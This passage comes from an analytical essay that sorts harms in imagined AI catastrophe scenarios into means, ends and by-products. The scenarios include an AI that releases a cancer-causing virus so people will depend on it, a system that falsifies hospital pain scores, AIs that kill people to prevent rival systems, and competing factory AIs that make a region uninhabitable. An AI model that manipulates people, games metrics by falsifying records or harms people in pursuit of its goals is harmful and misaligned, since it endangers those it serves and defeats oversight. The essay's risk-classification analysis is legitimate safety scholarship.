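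In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI makes no threat. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for a cure. The cancers are clearly a means. The deaths are a by-product if a diagnosis is enough to make people ask for help, but the early deaths are also a means if people ask only after watching others die.

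### A system that values suffering

Suppose a hospital tries to train an AI system to reduce its patients' pain, but a programmer leaves out a minus sign, so the system learns to value pain for its own sake. The variables are the treatment, the patient's pain and the system's utility, which is the pain minus the cost of causing it.

If a patient were certain to be in pain anyway, the system would have no reason to spend effort hurting her, so it intended the pain. If the pain led to nothing else, the system would still cause it, so the pain is an end. This holds even if the system feels nothing towards its patients. Christiano also allows that some AI systems may just not like humans very much, in which case human deaths could be an end too.

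The verdict depends on whether the system values pain or the pain score in the hospital's records. Suppose it values the score, which runs from 0 to 10. It can raise a score from 0 to 10 by hurting the patient, which subtracts 1 from its payoff, or by falsifying the record, which subtracts 0.1. Hurting the patient is worth 9 and falsifying the record is worth 9.9, so the system falsifies the record and leaves the patient alone. If somebody locks the records, it starts hurting patients, but only as a means to higher scores. A system that values the pain itself would gain nothing from a false record.

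Even if we know that training rewarded suffering, we can't be sure which of these systems we have. MIRI argues that training tends to produce systems that pursue unpredictable substitutes for whatever their developers rewarded. An author who writes that a system's "objective" rewards suffering therefore needs to explain whether this means the score developers used in training or the goal the system learned to pursue.

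Unlike the other systems, the one that values pain would keep patients alive as a means to their suffering, because a dead patient feels no pain. Someone who monitored only the hospital's death rate might think the system was working well.

### Whether the author has already decided the answer

The main objection to applying the test to imagined catastrophes is that whoever writes a scenario decides what the system wants. If the writer makes the system indifferent to people, we will conclude that it didn't want their deaths as an end, and no evidence could prove us wrong. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, finds it hard to assess Yudkowsky and Soares's "often speculative arguments", and sorting the harms in a speculative story doesn't make the story any more likely.

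The objection is right about that, but an author usually specifies a goal and a series of events, and we still have to work out which harms the plan needed. The answer may not match the author's own summary. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". That fits the overheated planet, but not his argument that a system would kill people to stop them from building a rival. A reader who thought every death was a side effect might expect people to be safe if the system moved its industry into space.

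Applying the test also shows what the author has left out. In the story about the virus, we need to know whether people would ask for a cure before anybody died. With the potential rivals, we need to know whether the system could have disabled their computers instead. Once the author answers, each plan implies what would remove the system's reason to do harm, and what wouldn't:

| Scenario | Would remove the reason | Would not remove it |
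|---|---|---|
| Industry | An equally fast way to build without overheating Earth, if the system preferred it even slightly | Proof that people can't interfere |
| Bodies as material | Any cost greater than the value of the atoms | Shelters from the heat |
| Potential rivals | A cheaper and equally reliable way to stop people building a rival | Plenty of raw material |
| Threats | Certainty that no government will ever concede | Proof that the people in the city are harmless |
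| Suffering as an end | A change in what the system values | Meeting all its other needs |

The first row needs its qualification because a completely indifferent system would have no reason to prefer the cooler method to an equally good hot one, and might choose either. Even a tiny cost saving or a tiny concern for people would decide the choice.

These predictions hold only within each story, but readers can dispute them. A reader who thinks the system would kill potential rivals even after making them harmless must attribute another motive to it. Soares thinks it would also want their energy.

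### Harm that no system plans

*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* raises the possibility that conflicts between superintelligent systems could leave Earth uninhabitable. We can apply the test to each side's plan in such a conflict, but the test is harder to apply when harm results from many ordinary decisions and nobody has an overall plan.

Suppose 100 factories each have their own AI system. A system gains 5 by using a fast process instead of a slow one. If 60 or more factories use the fast process, the region becomes uninhabitable and every system loses 50, because each depends on customers who live there. A system that expects at least 60 others to use the fast process expects to lose 50 whatever it does, but it can gain 5 by using the fast process too. If they all expect this, they all use the fast process and end up with −45 each, when they would have had 0 if they had all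 used the slow one.

Each system intended to produce its own extra output, but not to make the region uninhabitable. It expected that to happen anyway and would have given something up to avoid it. The test gives no answer for the catastrophe as a whole, because the 100 systems had no shared plan.

This makes the problem harder to fix than the case of the single system that overheats Earth. That system would slow down if it cared even very slightly about people, but these 100 systems already value keeping the region habitable ten times as much as their extra output. Making them value it more wouldn't help as long as each expected the others to carry on. A reliable limit on the number of factories using the fast process would prevent the harm without changing what any of the systems valued.

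Many systems can share a plan. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, divided up some of the work. To look for a common plan among the factories, we could shut some down and see how the others respond. If the others take over the lost orders, their goal is probably the output. If they start polluting more without producing more, at least some of them may have a use for the pollution.

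### How published classifications use intent

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They point out that researchers, companies and policymakers often use the same word for different problems. "Intentional" is an example, because the repository's definition differs from the one used here.

*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and an unintentional risk as one due to an unexpected outcome. Risks whose intentionality is unspecified are classed as "other". The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone needed the outcome, so a foreseen by-product counts as intentional. If "expected" means "likely", a death that a system tried to cause would count as unintentional when its method was likely to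 fail.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI is mainly about the people responsible. One category covers harm from AI with so many creators sharing responsibility that no one is uniquely accountable. The 100 factories would fit this category if different companies had built their systems. Another covers AI that has a bigger effect than its creators expected, and a third covers AI that was expected to have a large effect but has a worse one than expected. In "willful indifference", the creators knowingly allow harm as a side effect of pursuing something else. The last two categories cover criminals and states that use AI to do harm deliberately.

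We can compare all three approaches using the system whose industry overheats Earth. Suppose one company built it and expected it to have a large effect on the world. The deaths are a by-product in every case, but the other classifications depend on who foresaw the deaths. The definition for the MIT column doesn't specify whose expectation counts, so we assume it is that of whoever made the decision.

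| Who foresaw the deaths | Counterfactual test | MIT repository | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system and the company | By-product | Intentional | Willful indifference |
| Only the system | By-product | Intentional if the AI made the decision, unintentional if the company did | Worse than expected |
| Only the company | By-product | Unintentional if the AI made the decision, intentional if the company did | Willful indifference |
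| Neither | By-product | Unintentional | Worse than expected |

Critch and Russell's taxonomy is closer to the test in that it separates foreseen side effects from deliberate harm. But it applies that distinction to the system's creators. Suppose the same company had built a system that killed people to stop them from making a rival system, and the company had not foreseen the killings. The taxonomy would still class the harm as "worse than expected", even though the system killed them as a means.

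The difference in definitions also affects how we should read statistics. The AI Incident Database, which applies the MIT categories to real events, lists 416 incidents as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. It defines intent by whether the risk is "presented as occurring as an expected or unexpected outcome", so the label also depends on how somebody described the event. We can't tell from these counts how many incidents involved a plan that depended on the harm. To find out, we would have to check the incident reports.
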